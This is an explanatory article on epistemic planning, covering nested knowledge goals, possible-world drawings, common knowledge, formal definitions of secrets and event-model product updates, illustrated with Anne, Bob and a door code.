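# Planning for goals about what agents know of each other's knowledge

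## Knowledge about knowledge, and what a planner is asked to do

Epistemic planning is the branch of automated planning in which a goal can concern what agents know as well as facts about the world. An automated planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. In ordinary planning, the goal is a fact about the world, such as the door being open or the parcel being at home. In epistemic planning, if Anne and Bob are standing in front of a locked door, the goal can be for Bob to know the code and to know that Anne does not. A goal about what one agent knows of another agent's knowledge or ignorance is a nested knowledge goal. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) lists coordination, communication and secrecy as the interactions that such planning can model. People who act together often have to know what the others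 know, and someone with a secret needs another person to remain ignorant of it.

### Possible worlds and the links between them

To logicians, a possible world is one complete way the facts might be, and an agent knows something when it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel, in *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic*, give about the smallest useful case, with two players at a door and two codes that might open it.

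For Anne and Bob, the drawing has two dots. At the left dot, which is the actual world, the first code opens the door, so the statement s, "the first code is correct", is true. At the right dot, the second code opens it, so s is false. A line labeled "Anne" joins the dots because she cannot tell the two worlds apart. Bob has no such line because he has read the code. Each dot also has a loop for each agent, since nobody can rule out the world they are in. A drawing like this, with worlds, links and a mark on the actual world, is called an epistemic state.

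K_b s, "Bob knows that s", is true at a world exactly when s is true at every world that Bob's links reach from there. Bob's links from the left dot reach only that dot, where s is true, so K_b s is true there. Anne's links from the left dot reach both dots, and s is false at one of them, so K_a s is false there. The same condition applies when the statement inside is itself about knowledge. K_b ¬K_a s (the sign ¬ means "not") is true when ¬K_a s is true at every world Bob's links reach. They reach only the left dot, where Anne doesn't know that s, so the goal about the door code is true in this drawing.

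Kw_b s, "Bob knows whether s", means that either K_b s or K_b ¬s holds. It is true at the left dot because Bob knows s there, and at the right dot because he knows ¬s there. Since it is true at both dots, Anne knows that Bob knows the code, although she does not know the code herself. She cannot also know K_b s, because she could then conclude s.

Some situations need more than two dots. Suppose Anne and Bob both know that the first code is correct, but Bob does not know that Anne knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) has a three-world drawing that fits this case, with s as the statement that the first code is correct. World 1 is actual, and s is true at worlds 1 and 2 and false at world 3. Bob's link joins worlds 1 and 2, and Anne's joins 2 and 3. At world 1, Anne can exclude the other two worlds, so she knows s. Bob cannot exclude world 2, but s is true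 there too, so he also knows s. At world 2, Anne could not exclude world 3, so she would not know s. Since Bob cannot tell whether world 1 or world 2 is actual, he does not know that Anne knows s. Worlds 1 and 2 agree on every fact about the door and differ only in what Anne knows. No fixed number of worlds is enough for every nested statement.

### Counting the levels

The depth of a statement is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) defines it recursively. A plain fact has depth 0. Putting "not" in front of a statement leaves its depth unchanged. A statement that joins two others with "and" or "or" has the larger of their depths. Putting K_i in front of a statement, for any agent i, adds 1.

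| Statement | In words | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| K_b s | Bob knows that the first code is correct | 1 |
| Kw_b s | Bob knows whether the first code is correct | 1 |
| K_b s and K_b ¬K_a s | Bob knows that it is correct, and knows that Anne does not know this | 2 |
| K_b ¬K_a K_b s | Bob knows that Anne does not know that Bob knows that it is correct | 3 |

All four are true in the two-dot drawing. Written out in full, Kw_b s contains two operators, but neither is inside the other, so its depth is still 1.

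In the drawing, each K takes one step along the links, so a statement of depth 3 can depend only on worlds up to three steps away. In a puzzle that Bolander and colleagues use, Anne and Bob receive consecutive numbers between 0 and 5, and each sees only their own. Anne has 3 and Bob has 4. At depth 1, Anne knows that Bob does not have 0, since he must have 2 or 4. At depth 2, Bob knows that she knows this, since for all he can tell she has 3 or 5, and either number would exclude 0. But at depth 3, Anne does not know that Bob knows that she knows it. She thinks Bob might have 2. If he did, he would think she might have 1, and if she had 1, she would think he might have 0.

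The word "order" needs more care than "depth" because sources count it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a waiter who spills gravy on a guest and apologises, and it calls a claim with four nested "knows" between the two of them fourth-order, which matches its depth. Work on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want, often starts counting one step later. In the Sally–Ann test, a child watches Ann move a marble while Sally is out of the room. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, model what the child should conclude. The child knows that Sally does not know where the marble is, which has depth 2. Psychologists usually call the test first-order because they count Sally's state of mind but not the child's. Depth is the safer measure because it counts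 every operator, and an "order" from another source may need 1 added to match it.

### Knowledge, belief and introspection

In this logic, knowledge is always true (if K_b s holds, so does s), but belief may be false. This difference matters to a planner, as Löwe and colleagues show in the next step of their door example. Anne secretly learns the code while Bob thinks that nothing has happened. Bob's links are now one-way arrows, and from the actual world they lead only to a world in which Anne does not know the code, so he wrongly believes that she does not know it. The goal "Bob believes that Anne does not know" is still met after the event, but the goal "Bob knows that Anne does not know" is not, although Bob's beliefs have not changed. A planner given only the belief goal would count this as success even though Anne has the code. If Bob later discovers the truth, the basic method leaves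 him with no world that he considers possible, and Löwe and colleagues point to richer logics of belief revision for such cases.

When links stand for knowledge, Bolander and Andersen, like many computer scientists, require them to form an equivalence relation. Every world links to itself, links run both ways, and two links in a row imply a direct one. The resulting logic is called S5, and it contains two principles about self-knowledge. Under positive introspection, if Bob knows something, he knows that he knows it. Under negative introspection, if he does not know something, he knows that he does not. The usual logic for belief, KD45, applies both principles to belief but replaces the requirement that whatever is known be true with the weaker requirement that beliefs be consistent.

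Philosophers have objected to both principles. Timothy Williamson argues against positive introspection for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Jaakko Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls quite controversial. The door example also counts against negative introspection. After Anne has secretly learned the code, Bob does not know that she is ignorant of it, because she isn't. Negative introspection implies that he knows he doesn't know this, but he feels sure that she is ignorant. A formal result raises the same problem. If knowledge obeys negative introspection, beliefs are consistent, and agents believe whatever they know, then an agent who believes that he knows something really does know it. S5 therefore suits stories in which people may be ignorant but are never mistaken, and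 a planner that deals with secrets will often need a different logic.

Where S5 does fit, K_b K_b s is true exactly when K_b s is, even though the rule gives it depth 2. Repeating the same agent's operator therefore adds nothing, and a further level adds content only when the agent changes.

Both logics also assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, an idealisation that critics call logical omniscience. No person does, as Hintikka noted, so a plan that relies on Bob drawing a long inference can fail because he doesn't draw it.

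### Common knowledge

If every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, the students have mutual knowledge of it, though each may think that she alone knows. If one of them then says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969. Other definitions followed, including Robert Aumann's in 1976.

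In a drawing of worlds, a single test replaces the endless list. A statement is common knowledge at a world if it is true at every world that can be reached from there by a chain of links, however long the chain is and whoever the links belong to. In the three-world drawing, Anne and Bob both know that the first code is correct, but Bob's link followed by Anne's leads to a world where it is wrong, so the code's correctness is not common knowledge. In the two-dot drawing, it is common knowledge that Bob knows whether the first code is correct, because that holds at both dots. Because a chain can be any length, no finite statement built from K alone can express common knowledge in general, so logicians add a separate operator, C.

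### The planning task

An ordinary planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who has to fetch his daughter's birthday present. Initially he is at home and the present is at the post office, unwrapped. He can go from one place to the other, pick the present up and wrap it. The goal is that he is at home with the present wrapped. A transition function maps a state and an action to the next state, and it is undefined where the action is impossible, such as wrapping the present before he has picked it up. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it solves the task if it leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. The father can reach his goal by going to the post office, picking up the present, going home and wrapping it.

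An epistemic planning task has the same three parts but defines them differently. The initial state is an epistemic state. An action is defined by how it changes the facts and, through a structure called an event model, by what each agent can notice of it. The goal is a formula that may contain knowledge operators. A solution is still a finite sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, after which the goal formula is true. The plan existence problem is to decide whether such a sequence exists, and with several agents no algorithm can do this in every case.

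Bolander's father gains an epistemic goal when the present has to be a surprise, because the daughter must not know at the end that he has it. Suppose she is at home and that anyone in the same place as him sees him wrap the present. The earlier plan now fails because she would see the wrapping, so he has to wrap the present at the post office before he goes home. The new plan uses the same four actions in a different order, and the present ends up in the same place.

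The door code example is an even smaller task. At first neither Anne nor Bob can tell the two worlds apart, and the first code is in fact correct. The available actions include reading the code aloud and showing it to Bob on a slip of paper while Anne watches from too far away to read it. If the code is read aloud, Bob learns it but so does Anne, and the rest of the goal fails. Showing Bob the slip removes his link between the worlds and leaves Anne's in place, which produces exactly the two-dot drawing, so the plan needs only this one step.

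Who is planning also matters. An outside observer can mark one world as actual, but Bob cannot do so before he has seen the slip. Bolander and Andersen therefore let a state have several marked worlds, which are all the worlds the planning agent considers possible, and count a statement as true only if it holds at every one of them. If Bob is the planner, the goals "Anne does not know s" and "Bob knows that Anne does not know s" are equivalent, because he can be certain of reaching the first only if it holds in every world he considers possible. He cannot plan with certainty for K_b s, since the slip may show the second code. He can plan for Kw_b s, because he knows that reading the slip will tell him whether s is true.

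Löwe and colleagues also ask whose actions a plan may use. In their single-agent version, one agent must be able to carry out the whole plan alone, assuming nobody interferes. In their adversarial version, the plan must succeed whatever the other agents do.

### Where the field came from

Epistemic logic is much older than epistemic planning. G. H. von Wright's work of 1951 began the modern formal study of knowledge, and Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted knowledge in terms of possible worlds. In the 1980s and 1990s, logicians and computer scientists extended the study to groups of agents. Dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how events change knowledge, developed from the 1990s on. In 1998, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced the product update, the rule that combines an epistemic state with an event model to give the next state.

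Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge published on planning for epistemic goals in 2002, using a different logic. The formulation in terms of event models came around 2010 and 2011, from two directions. Bolander and Andersen started from automated planning, where researchers usually represented a planner's uncertainty as a set of alternative states. Such a set captures what the planner does not know, but it does not represent what other agents know. Bolander and colleagues credit Bolander and Andersen's 2011 paper as the first to pursue planning on the basis of event models, and say that several others, including Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel, had the idea independently. However, the 2011 paper already cites a 2010 version of Löwe and colleagues' work.

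Löwe and colleagues came from logic and had computer games in mind. Their main example is a guard in the stealth game *Thief*, whose original program in effect gave him only two possible beliefs, that the thief is here or that the thief is not. In their version, the guard ambushes the thief if he believes the thief has not noticed him. If he thinks the thief may have noticed him, but thinks the thief does not believe the guard has noticed in return, he pretends to be unaware of the thief and then attacks by surprise. Otherwise he charges. Choosing between the trick and the charge requires a belief of depth 3.

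## Goals that say another agent does not know something

The guard in *Thief* chooses his attack by working out what the thief has failed to notice. A planner's goal can also depend on what another agent does not know, and such goals are easy to write incorrectly because moving the "not" changes their meaning. Let s again be the statement that the first code is correct. "Bob does not know that Anne knows s" is ¬K_b K_a s, and "Bob knows that Anne does not know s" is K_b ¬K_a s. Nobody can know a falsehood, so ¬K_b K_a s is true whenever Anne does not know s, whatever Bob thinks. If a planner receives it as a goal before Anne has learned the code, the empty plan is a correct solution. The goal's writer probably wanted Anne to learn the code without Bob finding out, which is K_a s ∧ ¬K_b K_a s (the sign ∧ means "and").

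### What Bob makes of Anne's knowledge

Agent a may want to know a secret s while b knows that she knows it (K_a s ∧ K_b K_a s), while b does not know that she knows it (K_a s ∧ ¬K_b K_a s), or even while b believes that she does not know it (K_a s ∧ B_b ¬K_a s). Here K_a means "a knows that" and B_b means "b believes that". Huang, Fang and colleagues use these three goals in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* to explain why a planner has to reason about nested belief.

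Three drawings are enough to separate these cases. The first has a single world, where s is true and each agent has only a loop, so Anne knows s and Bob knows that she does. The second is the three-world drawing from before. At world 1 Anne knows s, but Bob cannot exclude world 2, where she does not know it. The third shows the same three worlds after Anne has secretly read the slip. At world 1 Bob now has only a one-way arrow to world 2, so he wrongly believes that Anne does not know s.

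| Goal | Formula | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne knows s, and Bob knows that she does | K_a s ∧ K_b K_a s | single world | three worlds, at world 1 |
| Anne knows s, and Bob does not know that she does | K_a s ∧ ¬K_b K_a s | three worlds, at world 1 | single world |
| Anne knows s, and Bob believes that she does not | K_a s ∧ B_b ¬K_a s | after the secret reading, at world 1 | three worlds, at world 1 |
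| Bob knows that Anne does not know s | K_b ¬K_a s | two-dot drawing, left dot | three worlds, at world 2 |

The last row fails at world 2 even though Anne is ignorant there, because Bob cannot exclude world 1, where she knows.

If Bob believes that Anne does not have the code, he does not know that she has it, so a plan that deceives him also keeps him from knowing. But a plan can keep him from knowing without deceiving him, as at world 1 of the ordinary three-world drawing, where Bob has no opinion about whether Anne has the code. If he would change the lock on suspicion alone, Anne needs the plan that deceives him.

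The goal K_b K_a s also requires Bob to know s, which its author may not intend. Bob can work out that whatever Anne knows is true, so if he knows that she knows s, he knows s too. To let him learn that she has the code without learning the code, the goal has to be K_b Kw_a s, "Bob knows that Anne knows whether s".

Huang and colleagues write K for what an agent believes, truly or falsely, so in their notation the deception goal is K_a s ∧ K_b ¬K_a s. This goal would be impossible in a planner where K means knowledge, because K_b ¬K_a s would then imply ¬K_a s, which contradicts K_a s. Because K doesn't imply truth in their notation, their example task lists the fact that an agent is in a certain room separately from the fact that the agent "knows" this. A goal for Anne to have the right code must likewise include both parts, s ∧ K_a s.

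Their planner, which works with formulas instead of drawings, accepts a plan only if the description of every possible final situation implies the goal. A description that leaves open whether Bob knows s implies neither K_b s nor ¬K_b s. To make a goal of ignorance achievable, whoever writes the task therefore has to state Bob's ignorance explicitly at the start, and the actions have to preserve it.

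### Goals that contradict themselves

Some goals about ignorance cannot be achieved, whatever actions the planner has. One example is the goal that Anne knows both that s is true and that she does not know s, K_a(s ∧ ¬K_a s).

1. Suppose K_a(s ∧ ¬K_a s).
2. Whoever knows two statements joined by "and" knows each of them, so K_a s and K_a ¬K_a s.
3. Whatever Anne knows is true, so K_a ¬K_a s gives ¬K_a s.
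4. Steps 2 and 3 together give K_a s and ¬K_a s, which is a contradiction.

The goal is still unachievable if we replace knowledge with belief. Anne would have to believe s and also believe that she does not believe s. But if she believes s, positive introspection implies that she believes that she believes it. Her beliefs would then be inconsistent, which the usual logic of belief rules out.

The formula s ∧ ¬K_a s can be true. It is true at the left dot of the two-dot drawing, where the first code is correct and Anne cannot tell. Logicians call it a Moore sentence, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. If Bob tells Anne, "The first code is correct and you don't know it", he speaks the truth, but Anne then knows the code, so the sentence becomes false. van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2006), in *The secret of my success*, call such an announcement an unsuccessful update. Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean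 Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, use the stronger term "self-refuting", since announcing this sentence always makes it false.

Bob, however, can know the same sentence. At the left dot he knows s and knows that Anne does not know s, so K_b(s ∧ ¬K_a s) holds. A goal can therefore be impossible for Anne but easy for Bob, which is why van den Broek, in *You Don’t Believe This Is The Title*, defines Moore sentences relative to a particular agent.

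The trouble returns if Anne has to know what Bob knows.

1. Suppose K_a K_b(s ∧ ¬K_a s).
2. Anne knows that whatever Bob knows is true, so she can drop his operator and conclude what is inside it. This gives K_a(s ∧ ¬K_a s).
3. The first derivation shows that K_a(s ∧ ¬K_a s) is a contradiction.

Step 2 requires that whatever an agent knows is true. If K stands for belief instead, Anne can believe that Bob is sure of the first code without having an opinion of her own, because she thinks he may be mistaken. The goal is then reachable.

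With knowledge, replacing "that" with "whether" makes a similar goal possible. Anne can know that Bob knows whether s and that he knows she does not know s, written K_a(Kw_b s ∧ K_b ¬K_a s). The first part already holds in the two-dot drawing. The second part also holds there, because Anne knows s at neither dot and Bob's only link at each dot is a loop, so K_b ¬K_a s is true at both. This goal is sensible if Anne should learn whom to ask for the code without learning the code.

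*独知逻辑与秘密逻辑* (Xiong 2026), a Chinese paper on secrets and on what only one agent knows, gives two more impossible cases. Anne cannot know that only Bob knows s, since she would then know s too. It also cannot be true that only Anne knows that Bob knows s, because by positive introspection Bob knows that he knows s. People who say this usually mean "only Anne, apart from Bob", and a goal formula has to include that exception.

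Testing a goal for contradictions before looking for a plan is useful. An algorithm can always determine whether a formula of this kind contradicts itself, but a search for a plan that does not exist may never stop.

### A definition of a secret

The formula K_b(s ∧ ¬K_a s), which Bob can satisfy and Anne cannot know, is also a definition of a secret. Xiong and his co-author Ågotnes built a logic on it. Aldini, Fazio and colleagues (2024), in *A logical perspective on intending to keep a true secret*, give their definition for any number of agents:

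S_a φ = K_a(φ ∧ ¬K_b φ ∧ ¬K_c φ ∧ …), with one ¬K for every agent other than a.

Here φ stands for any statement, and S_a φ means that φ is a's secret, which is to say that a knows that φ is true and that nobody else knows it. No other agent can ever know S_a φ, by the same steps that made K_a K_b(s ∧ ¬K_a s) impossible.

The outer K_a makes having a secret a stronger condition than being the only one who knows. At world 2 of the three-world drawing, only Bob knows s, but he considers it possible that Anne knows it too, so s is not his secret. Xiong treats the weaker condition separately, as exclusive knowing. The two are easy to confuse, and *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (Wang, 2026) gives the weaker one as Xiong and Ågotnes's definition of a secret. An outside planner has to choose which condition to use as the goal. If Bob makes the plan himself, the two goals are equivalent,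 because he can count only on what holds in every world he considers possible.

Keeping a statement secret does not keep everything that follows from it secret. Suppose the code is 4071 and only Bob knows this. "The code is 4071" can be his secret even if Anne knows that the code begins with 4, so hiding the first digit has to be a separate goal. If "the code is 4071" and "the code begins with 4" are both his secrets, then so is "the code begins with 40". Xiong and Ågotnes call this the interpolation rule. Bob knows that the code begins with 40 because he knows the whole code, and he knows that Anne does not know it, because otherwise she would know the first digit. A planner can therefore check the strongest and weakest statements in such a chain and skip those in between.

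The definition counts anything that one agent knows, and knows that no one else knows, as a secret, including what Bob dreamed last night. Wang avoids this by separately marking which facts count as secret. Aldini and colleagues instead add an intention. For them, a keeps φ secret from b if a knows φ, believes that b does not know it, and intends both that φ stay true and that b not know it. They require only belief about b's ignorance because a has no direct access to b's mind, so a can be keeping a secret that b already knows. This fits how people talk about keeping secrets, but it would be a poor test of whether a plan has protected the code.

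Their reason for including the truth of φ also applies to planners. Suppose a machine has to keep the private key of a Bitcoin wallet confidential. It could do so by destroying the wallet, which leaves no true statement about its key to know, or by erasing the only copy of the key, so that nobody knows it. Aldini and colleagues mention that around 20% of existing bitcoin appears to be in lost or stranded wallets, whose confidentiality nobody questions. In the door example, a planner whose only goal is ¬K_a s can succeed by resetting the lock so that s is false. If Bob still needs to open the door with the first code, the goal has to include K_b s, which also guarantees that s is true.

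### A secret that two people share

If Bob tells Carol the code, it is neither Bob's secret nor Carol's by Xiong and Ågotnes's definition, because they both know it. In general, S_a φ implies ¬S_b φ.

Xiong describes a case in which the two people never agreed to share anything. A man sets the PIN of his bank card at a cash machine, and someone behind him sees it without his noticing. The PIN is neither man's secret, since both know it. But the onlooker's knowledge of the PIN is his secret, because he knows that he has it and that nobody else knows he does. So S_a K_a φ can be true while S_a φ is false, and anyone writing a goal has to specify whether it protects the fact or someone's knowledge of the fact.

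The cash machine example also shows a limit of S5, the logic of knowledge with full introspection. It is a theorem of S5 that an agent always knows whether φ is its secret, but the cardholder is sure that the PIN is his secret when it is not.

A secret that a group keeps on purpose requires more than each member keeping φ from each outsider, as Aldini, Fazio and colleagues show in *On group secrets and the metacommunicative aspects of revealing a true secret*. Bob and Carol could both be hiding the code from Anne while Bob thinks he is also hiding it from Carol, and Carol need not believe that Bob is hiding it from anyone. Their definition therefore also requires the members to have a common belief that the group is keeping the secret and a common commitment to keep it. In one of their examples, an engineer tells a colleague about a flaw in their company's software and asks him to keep it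 quiet. He agrees not to reveal it himself but intends to push her to disclose it, so the two do not yet form a group of secret keepers.

A planner whose goals concern only knowledge can approximate this by making s ∧ ¬K_a s common knowledge between Bob and Carol. This gives them the knowledge they need to act together when the plan ends. It doesn't commit them to keeping s from Anne, so Carol may still tell her afterwards.

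### A secret that nobody knows exists

Sometimes Bob wants to hide even the fact that he has a secret. The formula S_b S_b s, "it is Bob's secret that s is his secret", doesn't express this goal, because in S5 it follows from S_b s. It is true in the two-dot drawing, where Anne knows that Bob has read the slip and therefore that either s or ¬s is his secret. She doesn't know that s is his secret, because for all she can tell the second code is correct and ¬s is his secret.

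Bob has to hide that he knows whether s, so the goal is S_b s ∧ S_b Kw_b s. A state that satisfies it must include worlds where he has not read the slip. Suppose there are four worlds, one for each combination of which code is correct and whether Bob has read the slip. Anne cannot tell any of them apart. Bob can tell them all apart except the two where he has not read the slip. In the actual world, the first code is correct and Bob has read the slip. He knows s and knows that Anne does not. He also knows that she does not know whether he has read the slip, since she cannot exclude the worlds where he hasn't. In the two-dot drawing S_b Kw_b s fails, so the formula distinguishes a secret Anne knows about from one she doesn't. A planner would produce the first kind by showing Bob the slip while Anne watches from a distance, and the second by showing it to him when she cannot see that anything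 has happened.

### Why knowledge lasts and ignorance may not

The two kinds of goal behave differently over the steps of a plan. In the product update, as Bolander defines it, an agent's link joins two worlds after an action only if the agent's link already joined the worlds they came from and the agent cannot tell apart the events that led to them. An action can therefore remove links, but it cannot create a link between worlds that came from worlds the agent could already tell apart.

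Suppose Bob knows s, and no action changes which code is correct. Every world his links reach after an action comes from a world they reached before it. Since s was true in that earlier world, it is still true after the action, so Bob still knows s. The same argument applies to every later action in the plan.

Anne is ignorant of s only while a link connects the actual world to a world where s is false, so at least one such link must remain after every action. If she sees the slip clearly, no such link remains. She then knows s, and by the argument just given for Bob, she will still know it at the end. A plan that ends with Anne ignorant of s must therefore keep her ignorant at every step, so the planner can discard a partial plan as soon as she learns the code, without considering later actions. By contrast, the planner can achieve K_b s at any step and needs no further action to preserve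 it.

The same distinction applies to nested goals. K_b K_a s persists for the same reason as K_b s, since any chain of links after an action comes from a chain before it. Common knowledge of s and K_a Kw_b s also persist. But K_b ¬K_a s can be lost, even though it too begins with K. If Anne reads the slip in front of Bob, he no longer knows that she is ignorant of s, because that has stopped being true, though he has forgotten nothing. Holliday and Icard study the closely related question of which statements stay true when an announcement removes some worlds. A planner that has established K_b ¬K_a s, or made s Bob's secret, has to check it again after every later action.

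This argument assumes that agents do not forget, and under the product update they cannot. It also assumes that K means knowledge rather than belief. In a system like that of Huang and colleagues, new information can overturn an old belief, so Anne might come to believe s and later be wrong about it again. A planner that discards a plan as soon as she believes s could then discard a solution.

The fact itself must also stay fixed. When a secret has leaked, people often change the fact. The owner of a stolen password sets a new one, since nobody can make the thief forget the old one. Bob could likewise change the lock's code, but the door example has only two codes, so if Anne knows that the first was correct and sees that Bob has changed it, she also knows the new one.

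## How an action changes what agents know about each other

When Bob reads the slip of paper with the code on it, what Anne learns depends on what she notices. If she watches him, she knows that he now has the code. If she suspects nothing, she goes on thinking that he doesn't have it. If she was out of the room, she may not know either way. Bob learns the same code in each case, but a nested goal, such as Anne knowing that Bob has the code, can hold in one case and fail in another. A planner therefore needs a description of each action that includes what every agent can notice about it, and a rule for working out how the action changes what the agents know about each other.

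### Event models and the product update

Write W for the set of worlds in an epistemic state, R_i for agent i's links and L(w) for the facts true at world w. The description of an action has almost the same structure, with events in place of worlds. Bolander and colleagues define an event model as a tuple (E, Q, pre, post):

- E is a finite set of events that may be taking place.
- Q_i is the set of agent i's links between events. A link from e to f means that when e takes place, agent i considers it possible that f is taking place.
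- pre(e) is the precondition of e, a formula that must be true at a world for e to occur there.
- post(e) assigns a formula post(e)(p) to each fact p. After the event, p is true exactly if that formula was true before it.

An action is an event model in which the event that actually takes place is marked. If event e only gives someone information, post(e)(p) is p for every fact p, so no fact changes. If e is Bob pressing a switch that changes the lock from one code to the other, post(e)(s) is ¬s, so the first code is correct afterwards in exactly the worlds where it was wrong before.

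The product update combines the state with the action:

W′ = {(w, e) : pre(e) is true at w}

(w, e) R′_i (v, f) if and only if w R_i v and e Q_i f

L′(w, e) = {p : post(e)(p) is true at w}

Each new world pairs an old world with an event that can occur there. The new actual world pairs the old actual world with the marked event, and the action is impossible if that event's precondition is false in the old actual world. The rule about links, in the middle line, explains why knowledge lasts.

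### Bob reads the slip

Suppose the slip lies face down on a table and nobody has read it. There are two worlds. At w1, the actual world, the first code is correct, so s is true. At w2 the second code is correct and s is false. Anne and Bob each have a link between the two worlds. Bob may do one of three things. In event r1 he turns the slip over and reads the first code, which can happen only where s is true. In r2 he turns it over and reads the second code, which can happen only where s is false. In n he leaves the slip alone, which can happen in either world. Bob can tell these events apart, and none of them changes the code.

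If Anne watches Bob from across the room, she can see that he is looking at the slip, so the event model contains only r1 and r2. Anne has a link between them because she cannot read the slip from there. Of the four pairs of a world and an event, only (w1, r1) and (w2, r2) remain as new worlds, because r2 cannot occur at w1 and r1 cannot occur at w2. Anne has a link between the new worlds because she had one between w1 and w2 and has one between r1 and r2. Bob also had a link between w1 and w2, but he has none between r1 and r2, so he can now tell the new worlds apart. The result is the two-dot drawing, in which Bob knows s and Anne knows that he knows whether s.

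If Anne suspects nothing, the model contains all three events. She thinks the event is n whichever one takes place, so her arrows from r1 and r2 lead only to n. The update produces (w1, r1), (w2, r2), (w1, n) and (w2, n), and the actual world is (w1, r1). Bob's only arrow there is a loop, so he knows s. Anne's arrows lead to (w1, n) and (w2, n), where Bob knows no more than she does, so she wrongly believes that he does not know whether s. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to (w2, r2), so only three worlds are reachable. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, get the same diagram from a story about a coin in a closed box, where someone outside the door tells Bao which side is up before he joins his friend Amina. They remark that the correct model is hard to draw by hand, which is a good reason to have a rule that computes it.

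If Anne steps out for a minute and cannot tell afterwards whether Bob looked, the three events are the same, but her links now join all of them. The update produces the same four worlds, and Anne cannot tell any of them apart. Bob's only link is between (w1, n) and (w2, n). This is the four-world state from the discussion of secrets, in which even the fact that Bob has read the slip is his secret.

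| Goal | Formula | Anne watches | Anne suspects nothing | Anne cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob knows s | K_b s | holds | holds | holds |
| Bob knows that Anne does not know s | K_b ¬K_a s | holds | holds | holds |
| Anne knows that Bob knows whether s | K_a Kw_b s | holds | fails | fails |
| Anne believes that Bob does not know whether s | B_a ¬Kw_b s | fails | holds | fails |
| Bob knows that Anne does not know that he knows whether s | K_b ¬K_a Kw_b s | fails | holds | holds |

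The last two columns differ only in the row about belief. Baltag and colleagues explain why with their version of the story, in which Amina is sure that Bao hasn't learned which way up the coin is. Nothing she has seen rules out that he has, so strictly speaking she does not know that he hasn't. If links depend only on what an agent can rule out, an unsuspecting Anne has links between all four worlds, just like an Anne who cannot tell. A separate set of arrows is therefore needed to show what she believes.

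Suppose now that Bob never touched the slip while Anne was out. Before she left, she knew that he did not know the code (K_a ¬Kw_b s). When she comes back, she no longer knows this, although nobody has learned anything about the code. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the same effect with a playing card that a player leaves face down on the table while he is out of the room. A planner that must preserve K_a ¬Kw_b s therefore has to treat leaving Bob alone with the slip as violating the goal, whether or not he looks.

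The card example also shows that an event model only has to describe the event itself, so a planner can use the same model in any state. The player who left the room knows that his card is red, yet the event model includes an event in which his opponent looks at it and sees white. The update removes this event because its precondition is false in every world that remains. Similarly, if Anne already knows s, the model in which she watches Bob read the slip gives the correct result, K_a K_b s.

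When Bob makes the plan himself, he marks both r1 and r2, and the result has two marked worlds that no link for Bob connects. Bolander calls this plan-time uncertainty, because Bob does not know in advance which world he will reach but will know when he gets there. Anne's link between the same two worlds represents run-time uncertainty, which remains after the action.

### Public, semi-private and private actions

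An action is public if every agent can tell which event is taking place. The simplest is a truthful public announcement of a statement φ, which has a single event with precondition φ and a loop for every agent. It removes the worlds where φ is false and keeps the links between the remaining worlds. An action is private if outsiders believe that nothing has happened, as when Bob reads the slip and Anne suspects nothing. An action is semi-private if outsiders know which events are possible but not which one is taking place. Baltag and colleagues call these actions fair-game announcements. Bob's reading is semi-private if Anne watches him, and also if she cannot tell whether he looked, because "nothing happened" is then one of the events she considers possible.

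What agents learn about each other depends on which messages they think could have been sent, as well as on the message itself. In another example from Baltag and colleagues, Amina holds clubs, Bao holds hearts and Chandra holds spades, and each player sees only their own card. If Amina shows Bao her card while Chandra sees only its back, Bao learns the whole deal, and Chandra knows that he has. Suppose instead that Bao openly asks Amina to whisper the name of a card she does not hold, and she whispers "spades". Bao again learns the whole deal, since he has the hearts himself. But as far as Chandra knows, Amina might have whispered "hearts", which would have told Bao nothing, so Chandra does not know whether he knows the deal. Both actions achieve the goal "Bao knows Amina's card", but only the whisper keeps Chandra from knowing that he knows it.

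The whisper also increases the number of worlds in the state from 6 to 12, because there are six ways to deal the cards and two true answers for each deal. Since the state keeps growing with each action, planners usually merge worlds in which exactly the same statements are true.

Who observes an action can depend on the state in which it takes place. In the example of the father wrapping the birthday present, Bolander puts a condition on the arrows in the event model: an agent has an arrow from "he wraps it" to "nothing happens" only if the agent is somewhere else. One description then covers both wrapping at home in front of the daughter and wrapping unseen at the post office. An agent may also observe only part of an action. Someone standing next to the father when he phones the post office may hear his question but not the answer, so the event model must represent this person as knowing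 that he asked but not what he learned. Bolander warned in 2017 that writing such models was far from trivial and that many problems were still unsolved.

### Two people with consecutive numbers

Even a public action can leave one agent unsure of what another has learned. Take the puzzle from Bolander and colleagues again, with consecutive numbers from 0 to 5, Anne holding 3 and Bob 4. If (3,4) stands for the world where Anne has 3 and Bob has 4, the worlds that chains of links can reach form a line:

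(5,4) — Bob — (3,4) — Anne — (3,2) — Bob — (1,2) — Anne — (1,0)

Bob cannot tell (3,4) from (5,4) because he has 4 in both, and Anne cannot tell (3,4) from (3,2) because she has 3 in both. At the ends of the line, one player would know both numbers. If Anne had 5, she would know that Bob has 4, and if Bob had 0, he would know that Anne has 1.

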